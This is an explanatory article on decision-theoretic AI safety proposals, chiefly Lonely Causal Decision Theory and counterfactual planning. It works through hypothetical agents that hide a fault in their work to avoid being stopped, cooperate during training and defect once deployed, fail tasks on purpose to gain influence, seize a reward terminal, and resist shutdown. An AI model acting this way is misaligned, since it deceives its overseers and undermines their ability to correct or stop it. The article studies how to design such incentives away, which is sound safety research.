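# AI agents that choose actions without modelling their own influence on the world

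## How an agent represents the effects of its own actions

An AI agent here means a system that chooses actions for their likely effects. A chess program captures a queen because of the positions that follow, and a recommender system picks posts because of the clicks they will get. This is usually what people want from such systems, but it can be harmful when the actions also influence people. An agent that can predict how its overseer will react to a message can choose the message for that reaction, and a false message may serve its goal better than a true one. A similar worry is that an agent will seek money or computing power, or try to stay switched on, because each of these helps with almost any goal. Researchers call these convergent instrumental goals, and *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) lists resource acquisition and self-preservation among them.

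Several AI safety proposals aim to make agents choose actions without considering some or all of their own influence. The idea is that a system has no reason to deceive people if it does not treat its outputs as a way of changing them. Some proposals change the system's model of the world, some change its goal, and others change how its developers train it. Comparing them requires a notation for influence, and most of the formal work uses causal influence diagrams.

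### Causal influence diagrams

A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows, with no loops, where each arrow stands for a direct causal influence. The test for an arrow is an intervention. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) says roughly that A causes B if changing A from outside would also change B. The notation do(X = x) means that someone replaces whatever normally determines X with the constant x and leaves every other relationship alone. This can change variables downstream of X but not those upstream. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) borrows a standard example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, and the alarm brings a call from the security company. Setting off the alarm by hand brings the call but has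 no effect on whether there is a burglar or an earthquake.

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with three kinds of node. Decision nodes are the points where an agent chooses, utility nodes represent what the agent is trying to maximise, and chance nodes represent everything else. An arrow into a decision node marks something the agent knows when it chooses. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with a system that recommends a daily calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The right intake depends on how active the user is, which the system cannot observe, so it relies on the step count from a fitness tracker. The diagram has an arrow from activity to step count, a dotted arrow from step count to the recommendation, and arrows from both the recommendation and activity to fitness.

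The diagram shows only how the variables are connected. A full model also gives a probability distribution for every node except the decision, which is determined by the agent's policy (its rule for choosing an action based on what it observes). Influence diagrams were first developed to help people make decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses them to predict what a machine-learning system will do after its developers train it on a given objective. The prediction assumes only that the system is competent enough to find a policy that does well on that objective, so it requires no knowledge of the system's internals.

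### Choosing by causal effect

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the action whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. In the notation of MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, an agent facing decision D computes, for each available action d,

E[U | do(D = d), Obs = obs]

and takes the action with the largest value. The agent conditions on its observations in the ordinary way, as evidence. It treats its own action as an intervention.

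Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, shows the difference between causal decision theory and its main rival, evidential decision theory. A transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor, right 99% of the time in the version MacDermott and colleagues use, has put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Evidential decision theory treats your choice as evidence about what was predicted, so taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. A causal decision theorist replies that the prediction has already been made, so whatever the probability p that the million is there, taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more.

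Philosophers still disagree about which answer is right, but the operation do(D = d) matters more here. It deletes the arrows into the decision, so the agent's choice carries no information about its own causes. It leaves the arrows out of the decision in place, so a CDT agent takes full account of how its action would affect other people, including when that action is a lie. The safety proposals alter these outgoing arrows.

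The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes another version of CDT, by Brian Skyrms. The agent sorts the facts into those its act may influence and those it may not, computes the act's expected utility for each possible setting of the facts beyond its influence, and then averages the results. The versions agree in ordinary cases, but Skyrms's is useful here because it makes the sorting explicit. An agent that wrongly classed its overseer's decisions as beyond its influence would follow the same rule but make very different choices.

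### Instrumental control incentives

Some effects of an action are by-products, and others are part of how the action pays off. Everitt, Carey and colleagues capture the latter with the instrumental control incentive, an agent's incentive to influence a variable because doing so raises its utility. The formal definition works by an odd-looking hypothetical. Suppose the agent acts as its best policy directs, except that one variable X takes the value it *would have had* under some other action d. Everything else responds to the action actually taken. If expected utility then differs from what the agent would normally get, and some such difference turns up for every optimal policy, there is an instrumental control incentive on X in that situation:

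E[U, with X as it would be under d | what the agent knows] ≠ E[U | what the agent knows]

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online, hoping for good test results. Going online affects attendance, and attendance affects the results, so the lecturer has an incentive to control attendance. Illness among the students also affects attendance. The lecturer would cure everyone if that were possible, but the decision about the lecture cannot affect illness, so there is no control incentive on it. An agent has a control incentive on a variable only if it can influence the variable and also stands to gain or lose by it.

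Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if some directed path runs from the decision to a utility node through X. If there is no such path, a safety engineer can rule out the incentive, whatever the numbers in the model. If there is a path, an incentive exists for some choice of numbers, but the diagram does not show whether it exists in the case at hand or how strong it is.

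Deception and power-seeking both fit the pattern. The path from a misleading report to the agent's utility runs through the human's beliefs and then the human's decision. The path from acquiring resources runs through the money or computing power gained and then the tasks these make possible. Everitt, Carey and colleagues interpret the computer scientist Stuart Russell's worry that an advanced system would manipulate its overseer as an instrumental control incentive on the overseer's behaviour. Their own example is a recommender system that shows posts that change the user's opinions, which in turn affect how much the user clicks. The user's opinions lie on the path to the system's utility, and if emotional users click more predictably, the system may increase its utility by showing posts that stir strong emotions.

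The test does not distinguish manipulation from honest influence. A tutoring program that explains a proof also works by changing what the student believes, so its diagram has the same shape as a manipulative program's. Some proposals accept this limitation for the sake of safety. The essay *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* argues that nobody has defined deception precisely enough to forbid it directly, so it is better to forbid something broader that includes it.

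### An invented example: the fault report

In a made-up example, an AI assistant running a long job finds a fault in its own work. It can report the fault or hide it, and a human then decides whether to let the assistant continue. The assistant's utility is 10 if the human lets it continue, plus 1 if its report was honest. The human lets it continue with probability 0.9 if the assistant hides the fault and 0.4 if it reports the fault.

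A CDT agent with an accurate model compares two numbers:

| Action | From being allowed to continue | From honesty | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the fault | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Report the fault | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 1 | 5 |

The assistant hides the fault. In the diagram, the assistant's decision affects utility directly, which favours reporting by 1 point, and through the human's decision, which favours hiding by 5 points. Applying the definition from the last section confirms the incentive. If the assistant hides the fault but the human decides as if the assistant had reported it, expected utility falls from 9 to 4.

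A designer could fix this without changing the agent's causal model, either by rewarding honesty with more than 5 points or by having the human let the assistant continue more than 80% of the time after an honest report. Both remedies depend on setting these numbers correctly, and nobody knows the correct values in a real system.

If the arrow from the report to the human is deleted, the assistant assigns a fixed probability p to being allowed to continue, whatever it says. Hiding the fault is then worth 10p and reporting it is worth 10p + 1, so reporting wins by one point for every value of p, and the designer does not need to know how the human reacts. The weakness of this fix is that it relies on the extra point for honesty. Without that point, both options are worth 10p, and the assistant's model gives it no reason either to hide the fault or to report it.

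### Four ways of leaving the effects out

At least four designs would remove the human's reaction as a factor in the assistant's choice. They are easy to confuse because, if they work as intended, the assistant reports the fault under all of them. They differ in what the assistant would answer if asked how the human will react to its report.

One design has no self-model, meaning that no part of its world model represents the system itself. The world model may describe the faulty job and the human supervising it in detail, but it has no variable for the system's own report, so the system cannot compute the effect of intervening on that report. It states whether there is a fault because that is the computation it runs. The *self-unaware oracle* is an example of this design, where an oracle is an AI system whose only intended output is answers to questions.

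Another design represents itself and its outputs but believes that the outputs have no effects. Asked about the human, it would give the same probability p for either report. The *epiphenomenal oracle* is the pure case; philosophers call something epiphenomenal when it has causes but no effects. Lonely causal decision theory (LCDT), the subject of the essay on myopic decision theory, is a partial case. (Myopic, in this literature, means ignoring effects beyond some set limit.) LCDT applies CDT after cutting every link by which the agent's action would affect another decision, including its own later ones, but keeps the agent's influence over ordinary objects. Saying that an LCDT agent "believes" it cannot influence people is a little loose, because in the essay the agent makes the cuts only at the moment of choice. The false picture is therefore limited to its planning model, the causal model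 in which it evaluates its actions. Elsewhere it can keep an accurate model in which people respond to what it says.

A system can also model its effects correctly but leave them out of its objective. Such an assistant would correctly answer 0.9 and 0.4, but the difference would not affect its score. *Path-specific objectives* work this way. In the recommender example, Carey, Fox and Everitt describe scoring the content actually shown against the preferences the user would have had after seeing safe content, so that changing the user does not raise the score. For the fault report, a designer might score the assistant as though the human had always received an honest report. Hiding then scores 4 and reporting scores 5. The one-point margin is the same as when the arrow was deleted, although this assistant has no false belief. Carey, Fox and Everitt contrast path-specific objectives with impact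 measures, which penalise a system for changing things. Path-specific objectives only remove the incentive to mislead the human, who may still be misled by accident. The *counterfactual oracle* also fits best in this group. Its score depends only on how accurate its answer is in cases where nobody reads it, but it can still predict what readers would do.

In the remaining design, the developers never train the system on the effects of its outputs. The restriction applies to how the system was trained, and its world model might look normal on inspection. It has learned from records of how people treat AI assistants, so it too might answer 0.9 and 0.4. The claim is that training never rewarded it for using those figures to choose a report. One example is *consequence-invariant training*, which never rewards, penalises or selects the system based on the effects of its deployed outputs. This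 method is part of the Scientist AI proposal for a predictor that has no goals of its own.

All four designs aim to make a system consequence-blind, meaning that it ignores the effects of its output when choosing that output. Some are more likely than others to fail as the system learns more. A system without a self-model might infer that it exists, and one with a false model of its influence can encounter evidence against that model. An objective that ignores an effect is not a belief that evidence could refute. The training-based design's vulnerability is harder to judge, because the design relies on the system not developing a habit of considering its effects in some other way, without being rewarded for it.

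### Whether such a system is still an agent

The discussion so far has assumed that the modeller knows where the decision nodes go. Kenton and colleagues object that people often just assume this, and propose an experimental test instead. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world.

A small example is a mouse on a strip of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right finds the cheese 70% of the time and going left 30%, so the mouse goes right. If the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will start going left. That change of policy marks it as an agent. A rock that is the right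 size to block a pipe fails this test, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. If the experimenters make the mouse's position irrelevant to getting cheese, its choice no longer depends on how slippery the ice is, so they can infer that position mattered to it only as a means.

It is less clear whether a thermostat is an agent. It will not adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would work that way. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour in response to rewards, because the training process adapts but the finished policy does not.

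Applying the test to the assistant with the fault shows that, on this definition, a system can be an agent with respect to one variable but not another. If the human now lets the assistant continue with probability 0.95 after an honest report and 0.2 when a fault is hidden, the ordinary CDT agent switches from hiding to reporting, because reporting is now worth 10.5 and hiding only 2. The LCDT version reports both before and after the change, because honesty earns it one point either way, so it does not behave as an agent with respect to the human's decision. But it would start hiding faults if the designer turned the point for honesty into a penalty, so it remains an agent with respect to the part of the world that its planning model still connects to its action.

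Redrawing the diagram may not remove an incentive once the process that created the agent is included. Everitt, Carey and colleagues had suggested repairing the recommender by rewarding it for *predicted* clicks, computed from a separate model of the user's original tastes. In the new diagram no path runs from the posts through the user's changed opinions to the reward, so by the path test the incentive is gone. Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the model of the user came from. If engineers fitted it to past click data, as they commonly do, the data already reflect how users changed in response to what they saw. Had users changed differently, the model would predict different clicks and training would produce a different recommender. By the causal definition, the system is therefore still influencing its users in a goal-directed way, along a route that the diagram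 does not show. Everitt, Carey and colleagues had warned that the prediction must leave such changes out, and suggested training the model on how many clicks each post would get if shown on its own. Two recommenders with the same diagram can therefore have different incentives. Kenton and colleagues accept that this casts doubt on reading incentives from diagrams alone, and conclude that the method is reliable only where the rules governing the non-decision variables do not depend on other such rules.

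It is then an open question whether a fully consequence-blind system would be an agent at all. An oracle that works exactly as its designers intend would give the same answers if people used them differently, even after retraining under the new conditions, so it is not an agent with respect to its readers. Yet if its developers changed the rule for scoring accuracy, retraining would produce a different oracle, so the oracle and its training process together still count as an agent with respect to the score. Kenton and colleagues' account allows both conclusions, because what counts as a decision depends on which variables the modeller includes.

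## Lonely causal decision theory: an agent that treats other agents as beyond its influence

In the fault-report example, deleting the arrow from the report to the human was enough to make the assistant honest. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger, 2021) makes this deletion a general rule for choosing actions.

Shimi and Hubinger did not try to forbid deception directly, partly because it lacks a precise definition. Such a definition would have to specify what people want, and doing that would nearly solve AI alignment already. Even a perfect definition might be impossible to enforce, because deceiving is often easier than detecting it. They give the example of a painting AI that could easily copy an obscure picture, while its overseers would have to search through a huge number of pictures to show that it had.

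They settled on a broader restriction, myopia. A system that deceives its overseer usually behaves well now in order to gain something later, so a system that never plans for later has little reason to deceive.

### Why a short time horizon is not enough

The simplest kind of myopia is a limit on how far ahead the agent plans. Shimi and Hubinger object that nobody knows where to set the limit. If it is too short the agent is useless, and if it is too long the agent can deceive.

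Even limiting an agent's concern to the current episode can fail. In *Open Problems in Myopia*, Mark Xu and Hubinger imagine an agent with a button that gives it 1 point in the current episode and takes away 10 points in the next. They want the agent to press the button, because an agent that refrains is giving up reward now for reward later, as a deceptive agent does. An agent that cares only about the current episode seems bound to press it.

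One reason an agent that cares only about the present episode might still not press is that it may assume its predecessor in the last episode thinks exactly as it does. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, so it gets 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained too, so it gets 0. This reasoning, in which an agent treats its own choice as a guide to what similar agents choose, is usually called superrationality.

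The agent may also be unsure which episode it is in. Suppose pressing the button takes 10 points from every agent after episode 1,000. An agent that puts a probability above 10% on being one of those later agents expects to lose more than the 1 point it gains, so it does not press the button. An AI system that cannot tell whether it is in training or deployed might similarly behave well in case it is in training.

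Xu and Hubinger blamed these failures on the agent being too clever, and listed the properties they wanted in a "dumb decision theory". An agent using it would defect against copies of itself, break any deal that depended on superrationality and never wonder which agent it was. It would also never become or build an agent with a different decision theory. CDT meets most of these conditions but fails the last, because in some problems a CDT agent would do better with another theory and so has a reason to switch.

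Lonely causal decision theory (LCDT) modifies causal decision theory (CDT) to try to fix this. Shimi and Hubinger first planned to judge LCDT on puzzles like Newcomb's problem, but found that these did not show how much ability an agent would lose by becoming myopic. They instead tested it on small tasks, some measuring usefulness and others deception.

### The rule, step by step

LCDT needs a causal model that marks which nodes are decisions, whoever makes them. The agent then does the following:

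1. It takes its causal model of the situation, including how other agents respond to what it does.
2. It finds every path from its present decision to another decision node, which may belong to a human, another AI system or the agent's own future self. It cuts the last link on each path.
3. It gives each of those nodes the distribution it would have if the agent's own action came from a fixed prior, meaning a set of probabilities for its actions that the agent holds before it deliberates.
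4. It computes the expected utility of each action in the altered model and takes the best one.

For a decision D that affects one human decision H, with prior π over the agent's actions, step 3 replaces the human's true response with

Q(H = h) = Σ π(d) × P(H = h | do(D = d)), summed over the actions d

and step 4 chooses the d with the largest E[U | do(D = d)], computed with Q in place of the true response.

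In the fault-report example, an assistant with a 50/50 prior over hiding and reporting the fault calculates that the human will let it continue with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65, whichever action it takes. Hiding the fault scores 6.5 and reporting it scores 7.5, so the assistant reports. The 7.5 is an overestimate, because reporting is actually worth only 5 points.

LCDT cuts only the last link into another agent's decision, so the agent can still plan everything up to that decision. If the assistant writes its report to a file that the human later reads, LCDT cuts the arrow from the file to the human's decision and keeps the arrow from the assistant to the file. The agent can also affect things downstream of another agent if its influence reaches them by another route. The assistant's utility depends on the human's decision, but honesty also adds its point to that utility directly,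 and the LCDT assistant acts on this direct effect.

In this example, the prior changed only the size of the two scores. Shimi and Hubinger say it can affect the choice only if the agent can influence some later outcome without going through another agent, and an agent downstream of its action also influences that outcome. Their example is an agent that wants to build a paperclip factory over several steps. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that doing the first half of the work loses the agent 1 point today and a finished factory is worth 10. If the prior gives a probability of 0.8 that the agent's future self will do the second half, starting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7. If the prior is that the future self will do nothing, starting is worth −1.

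An LCDT agent can therefore pursue a long plan without believing that it influences its later choices, because it can expect those choices to be helpful. When a commenter objected that this was hardly myopia, LCDT's proponents suggested "selective myopia" as another name. They also conceded that nobody had worked out where the prior should come from.

### The benchmark tasks

Several of the tasks reward the agent for matching a human's choice, and some replace the human with HCH. HCH is an imagined arrangement in which a person answers a question with the help of simulated copies of themselves. Each copy can put smaller questions to further copies, so HCH may be much more capable than one person thinking alone. Other tasks add a self-modification step, in which the agent first chooses which algorithm to run.

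The table gives the behaviour that Shimi and Hubinger want in each task and what they conclude the two theories do.

| Task | Wanted | CDT | LCDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Choose the human's likelier action | Does so | Does so |
| Iterated imitation | Match the human in the early rounds | Fails them on purpose | Matches |
| Approval from an automatic check | Choose the approved action | Does so | Does so |
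| Approval from a human | Choose the approved action | Does so | Has no preference |
| Imitating HCH | Choose HCH's likeliest action | Does so | Does so |
| Imitation or approval, with self-modification | Leave itself unchanged | Leaves itself unchanged | Has no preference about changing itself |
| Imitating HCH, with self-modification | Leave itself and its model of HCH unchanged | Changes its model of HCH | Has no preference about changing either |
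| (N,M)-deception | Always defect | Sometimes cooperates | Always defects |

In the imitation task, a human chooses one action with probability 1/4 and another with probability 3/4, and the agent scores 1 if it makes the same choice. The agent should always choose the second action, which gives it an expected score of 3/4. The agent's choice has no effect on the human's, so LCDT has no links to cut and behaves exactly like CDT. Imitating HCH works the same way. These tasks are trivial, but they show that an agent can ignore its influence over people and still use predictions about them.

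**Iterated imitation** is a task with N rounds that gives the agent a reason to do badly at first. In each of the first N − 1 rounds, the agent knows what the human will do and scores 1 for doing the same. In the last round, a match scores X. If the agent got every earlier round wrong, the human copies the agent in the last round, so the agent is certain to score X. Otherwise, the human picks one of two actions at random, and the agent has a 50% chance of scoring X.

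An agent that imitates the human throughout expects (N − 1) + X/2 points. An agent that deliberately fails every early round gets X points, which is more when X > 2(N − 1). With four rounds and a prize of 10, imitation is worth 3 + 5 = 8 points and deliberate failure is worth 10. A CDT agent chooses to fail because failing gives it control over the human's last choice, and an agent that follows evidential decision theory also chooses to fail.

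In the first round, an LCDT agent treats the human's last choice and its own later choices as fixed. Matching the human scores 1 and missing scores 0, so it matches, and it does the same in the second and third rounds. By the last round the human is choosing at random and the agent has no preference, so it ends with an expected 8 points. An agent that missed in the early rounds to influence the human's last choice would only loosely resemble a deceptive one, since it would look incompetent in those rounds while a deceptive agent would look good to its overseer. But both accept a worse result now to gain influence over a person later, and LCDT removes that motive.

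The approval tasks show a drawback of this approach. The agent chooses between two actions, and the right one earns 1 point of approval. If a simple program compares the agent's action with the right answer, both CDT and LCDT agents do well. If a human looks at the action and decides whether to approve, a CDT agent still does well, but an LCDT agent assumes its action can't influence the human's decision. With a 50/50 prior, it expects half a point for either action, so it has no reason to choose the one the human wants, even if it knows which one that is.

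The self-modification tasks check whether the agent would remove its own restrictions. In plain imitation, a CDT agent has nothing to gain by changing its algorithm, because its later self will already choose the action that CDT recommends. The HCH version also lets the agent alter the model of HCH that it has to match. If that model gives one answer with probability 3/4, the agent's expected score is 3/4, but the agent can raise it to 1 by first changing the model to always give that answer. A CDT agent makes this change, which corrupts the model it was supposed to learn from.

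LCDT cuts the links from the self-modification step to the agent's later decision and to the simulated people in HCH. The agent then expects the same score whether it modifies anything or not. Shimi and Hubinger assume that it will choose whatever takes the least effort, which is to do nothing. This is weaker than having a reason not to modify itself, because a small incidental benefit that reached the agent's utility without passing through any agents would be enough to make it modify itself.

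### The deception problem

The last task models an AI system that has to decide when to misbehave. The agent goes through N training steps watched by an overseer, then M unwatched deployment steps. At each step it can cooperate or defect. It cannot tell whether it is in training or deployment, and it forgets earlier steps.

Defecting in training earns 1 point and ends the game, while defecting in deployment earns 4 points. Cooperating moves the agent on to the next step, and an agent that cooperates to the end gets 0. The agent would score highest by cooperating through training and then defecting, but it has to use the same policy at every step, so the best it can do is defect with some probability p.

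Shimi and Hubinger say that, with one training step and one deployment step, most analyses put this probability at 1/3. That does not fit the payoffs they state. The agent defects in training with probability p, for 1 point. With probability (1 − p) × p it gets through training and then defects, for 4 points. Its expected score when it plans in advance is

p + 4p(1 − p) = 5p − 4p²

which is highest at p = 5/8, where it is about 1.56. Defecting with probability 1/3 is worth only about 1.22, and always defecting is worth 1.

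The figure of 1/3 probably comes from the puzzle behind the task, by the economists Piccione and Rubinstein. As the forum post *The Absent-Minded Driver* describes it, a driver on a motorway faces two exits that look the same and cannot remember whether he has already passed one. The first exit is worth 0, the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If he continues at each exit with probability c, his expected payoff is c² + 4c(1 − c), which is highest at c = 2/3, so he should leave at each exit with probability 1/3. The deception problem swaps the 0 and the 1, which changes the answer.

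It is also hard to say what a CDT agent does here because the calculation above treats the agent as choosing a policy in advance, while a CDT agent has to choose an action at a particular step without knowing which step it is. Piccione and Rubinstein thought the two points of view gave inconsistent answers. Aumann, Hart and Perry replied, in a paper with the same title as the forum post, that the considerations differ but there is no paradox.

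For the deception problem, causal decision theory can be made to agree with the ex ante optimal policy. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes generalised thirding, a rule that gives the agent probabilities for where it is, given its policy. Here the rule weights each step by how often the agent would reach it. The paper calls a policy ratifiable if each action it might take is causally best for an agent that assumes it is following that policy. An agent that defects with probability 5/8 always reaches the training step and reaches deployment 3/8 of the time, so it assigns probability 8/11 to being in training and 3/11 to being deployed. Defecting now is worth 8/11 × 1 + 3/11 × 4 = 20/11. Cooperating is worth 8/11 × 5/8 × 4, which is also 20/11, so the agent has no reason to depart from its policy. No other probability of defecting is ratifiable.

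Longer versions of the task make cooperation more attractive. Shimi and Hubinger see no reason for the probability of defecting to approach 1, except perhaps when deployment steps greatly outnumber training steps. With their payoffs, the best advance policy moves the other way. If q is the probability of cooperating at each step, the expected score is

1 + 3q^N − 4q^(N + M)

and it is highest where q^M = 3N / (4(N + M)). With one training step and ten deployment steps, the agent should defect about 24% of the time at each step. With a hundred deployment steps, it should defect about 5% of the time. It will have many more chances to defect after training, so it can afford to be patient. Correcting the numbers therefore makes the authors' point stronger, since the incentive to get through training by cooperating grows with the length of deployment.

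An LCDT agent always defects. In training, its reward depends on the overseer, which LCDT treats as beyond the agent's influence, so the agent expects the same reward from either action. In the version with one deployment step, defecting in deployment earns 4 points and cooperating earns 0, and no other agent comes between the action and the reward. Defecting is therefore the better choice overall if the agent thinks there is any chance that it is deployed.

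Shimi and Hubinger agree that a truly aligned agent would always cooperate, but the agent in this problem has a utility function that rewards bad behaviour. If it defects immediately, its developers see the problem in training and can change the system. In the discussion under the essay, Hubinger says LCDT is meant to ensure that an agent defects in deployment if and only if it defects in training. Developers could then adjust the agent until it behaved well in training and trust that it would go on behaving well. He says the theory is meant to produce an agent that is never deceptive, which is different from producing an aligned one.

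The guarantee holds only if the agent cannot tell training from deployment. If an LCDT agent knew it was in training, it would have no preference between the two actions and might happen to cooperate. Once it knew it was deployed, it would defect. This would surprise its developers as much as deliberate deception would, although the agent never intended to fool anyone.

### What the agent can no longer do

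An agent that expects no response from people cannot use their help. Shimi and Hubinger concede that an LCDT agent could not even ask a human to open a door. The request would work only by changing what the human decides, and the agent plans as if the human were equally likely to open the door whether asked or not.

The same problem affects an agent that gets its reward from a person. Koen Holtman, who works on related agent designs, pointed out in a comment on the LCDT essay that such an agent would be indifferent to its reward, because every policy would look equally good to it. The agent would do much better if its reward came from a sensor, or from software that the causal model did not count as an agent. It could then pursue its task and would have little incentive to manipulate bystanders into helping. LCDT is thus least useful for work that consists of dealing with people, such as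 advising, teaching or negotiating, and more promising for work on objects.

Shimi and Hubinger looked for a better bargain between safety and ability. They considered four variants and rejected all of them.

**LCDT[N]** lets the agent's influence pass through N other decisions before cutting the links. LCDT[0] is LCDT, and the theory approaches CDT as N grows. An agent using LCDT[1] could ask someone to open a door. But it could also deceive people, since deception requires only one step of influence over them. In the fault-report example, the agent would hide the fault, because the human's decision is the first one its report reaches and the agent would count that effect in full. In the reported results, LCDT[1] fails iterated imitation and does not always defect in the deception problem. It also modifies itself in every task that allows this except plain imitation.

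**Symmetric CDT** goes further than LCDT by also removing other agents' influence on one another, as though they were all LCDT agents. As a result, it predicts badly how any group of interacting people will behave. In HCH, for example, a person's answer depends on what their copies tell them, but a symmetric CDT agent would predict the answer as if the copies had no effect on it.

**Nash LCDT** cuts the same links as LCDT but replaces the prior with the assumption that downstream agents will do whatever gives the agent the least utility. This is harmless in the fault-report example, because the assistant expects the human to stop it in any case and still earns its point for honesty. But when the agent has to match HCH and could also modify it, the agent expects HCH to answer as unpredictably as possible, so all its own answers look equally good. The same happens when a human gives the approval.

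**Nash CDT** makes the same pessimistic assumption without cutting any links, so the agent expects other people to watch what it does and then choose the response that hurts it most. The authors thought this had all the problems of Nash LCDT and possibly more, and they doubted that such a paranoid agent would get much done.

### Using an LCDT agent as a simulator

Shimi and Hubinger argue that LCDT is useful because an LCDT agent could simulate something else that is both capable and safe, though they do not claim that it would make a good general assistant. The main candidate for simulation is HCH. The agent would predict how HCH would answer a question and give that answer itself, which it can do without influencing anyone. As Hubinger explains in the comments, the only part of its utility that the agent can affect without going through another agent is the difference between its own answer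 and HCH's. In its planning model it cannot change HCH, so it changes its own answer to match.

Such a simulator can produce plans that reach far into the future. If a question calls for a ten-year plan, HCH will think about the next ten years and the simulator must predict the result. The simulator aims only to predict what HCH would say, so any concern for the future in its output comes from HCH. An ordinary agent with the same task might change its current answer to make later questions easier to predict. An LCDT agent has no such motive, because it treats the people who ask those questions as agents it cannot influence.

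Developers can already train a system to copy recorded human behaviour. The argument for using LCDT instead is that HCH exists only as an idea, so nobody can record its behaviour. A simulator might be able to work out what HCH would do from a model of one person and a description of how the copies consult each other.

The system's safety therefore depends on what it simulates. If HCH would give a deceptive answer, a faithful simulator gives the same one. Hubinger was fairly confident that HCH would be safe, while Shimi was less convinced. They argue that LCDT would help even if HCH were unsafe. The simulator would have no reason to hide how it reached its answer, so researchers might be able to find the problem by inspecting its model of HCH. They also expect this model to be easier to understand than an ordinary trained network, because the agent has to represent HCH explicitly as part of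 a causal graph. As Joe Collman objected in the comments, LCDT does not ensure this, because the graph could contain a single node labelled HCH, with an opaque network inside it that does all the computation.

Hubinger later made a more limited claim for LCDT in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, published under his forum name (evhub, 2021), where he discussed a broader plan for building safe AI. He said LCDT shows that specifying myopia is no harder than specifying agency. A designer who could say exactly which parts of the world are agents would then know which links to cut.

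## Objections to planning with a deliberately false causal model

An LCDT agent works with two causal models, which Koen Holtman described in the discussion under *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* and called B and C. B represents how the agent's actions affect the world, including people, as accurately as the agent can. C is a copy of B with the LCDT cuts made. The agent finds the action that earns the most reward in C, then performs it in the real world, where B predicts the results more accurately.

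C is therefore deliberately worse at predicting people's behaviour than it could be. For this reason, Holtman considers LCDT an example of a broader approach he calls counterfactual planning. Most objections to LCDT concern what can go wrong when a capable planner relies on a model its designers know to be false.

### Counterfactual planning

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) splits an agent into a learning part and a planning part. The learning part builds a prediction function from past observations, and this function is judged only by how closely it matches the environment. The planning part uses the function inside a planning model that the designer has altered for safety.

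The simplest alteration is a short planning horizon. The agent keeps acting indefinitely but plans only N steps ahead each time, so it never acts for the sake of rewards further away than that. A mistake in its reward function about the distant future then does no immediate harm.

Holtman also designs an agent with an emergency stop button that works in the real world but does nothing in the planning model. The agent can foresee that someone will press the button, but in the planning model it then carries on as before, so it has no direct reason to spend effort guarding the button.

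A more elaborate design lets people send the agent improved reward functions through an input terminal. Suppose the current function counts new paperclips, and the agent can either make 10 paperclips or seize the terminal and install a function that gives 10^10000 points per step. With an accurate planning model, making paperclips earns 10 points now and at most 10 in the next step, while seizing the terminal earns nothing now and 10^10000 in the next step. The agent therefore seizes the terminal, and it would fight the people guarding it even with a 1% chance of winning. Holtman redraws the arrows in the planning model so that every future reward comes from the reward function in force now. Seizing the terminal then loses the agent 10 points in the current step and gains it nothing in the next.

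Planning with a deliberately false causal model is a new way to pursue an older goal, corrigibility, which means that an agent does not resist correction or shutdown. Earlier work used indifference methods, which add a balancing term to the agent's reward to cancel any gain or loss from the button or the terminal. Holtman had built such an agent, and he reports that the terminal agent behaves exactly the same way. He prefers the new construction because the diagram shows why the agent is safe, whereas the old one needed dense proofs.

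Shimi and Hubinger suspected that LCDT produces a kind of indifference, and Holtman replied that it definitely does. But LCDT does not meet Holtman's formal definition, under which an agent is indifferent to a variable if its expected utility in the planning model would stay the same whatever distribution was imposed on that variable. In the fault-report example, the LCDT assistant expects 7.5 points from an honest report. It would expect 11 if the human were forced to let it continue, and 1 if the human were forced to stop it. The assistant still has a large stake in the human's decision but sees no way to affect it, so it has a reason to use any route that the cut misses. The stop-button agent has no such reason, because the button does nothing in its planning model.

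### Which nodes are agents

LCDT requires marking which nodes in the causal model are agents. This is easy in a hand-written model of a game, but in a learned model a single node may represent a large part of the environment, including vases, conveyor belts and people, and it is unclear whether that node is an agent. Holtman suggests splitting such nodes so that the people have their own. He thinks even imperfect labels would suppress some manipulation.

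Splitting agents into parts too finely causes a worse problem. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* concedes that if the model represents a human as many small mechanisms, none of them an agent, LCDT lets the agent deceive that human. One commenter imagined an agent that believes it can't influence a person but can choose inputs to a certain biological neural network to get the outputs it wants. The agent could influence its own future self in the same way if it modelled itself as a processor whose logic gates it can change. A reply said the model should recognise when it is splitting an agent into parts and keep treating the whole as beyond its influence, but didn't explain how to build such a model.

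A designer could try to protect anything that counts as an agent at any level of detail. But a training process that rewards performance would then favour models in which no agents appear, because the system can act on anything that isn't labelled an agent. The experimental test for agents from Kenton and colleagues might help, but its result depends on which variables the modeller includes, and choosing those variables is the difficulty here.

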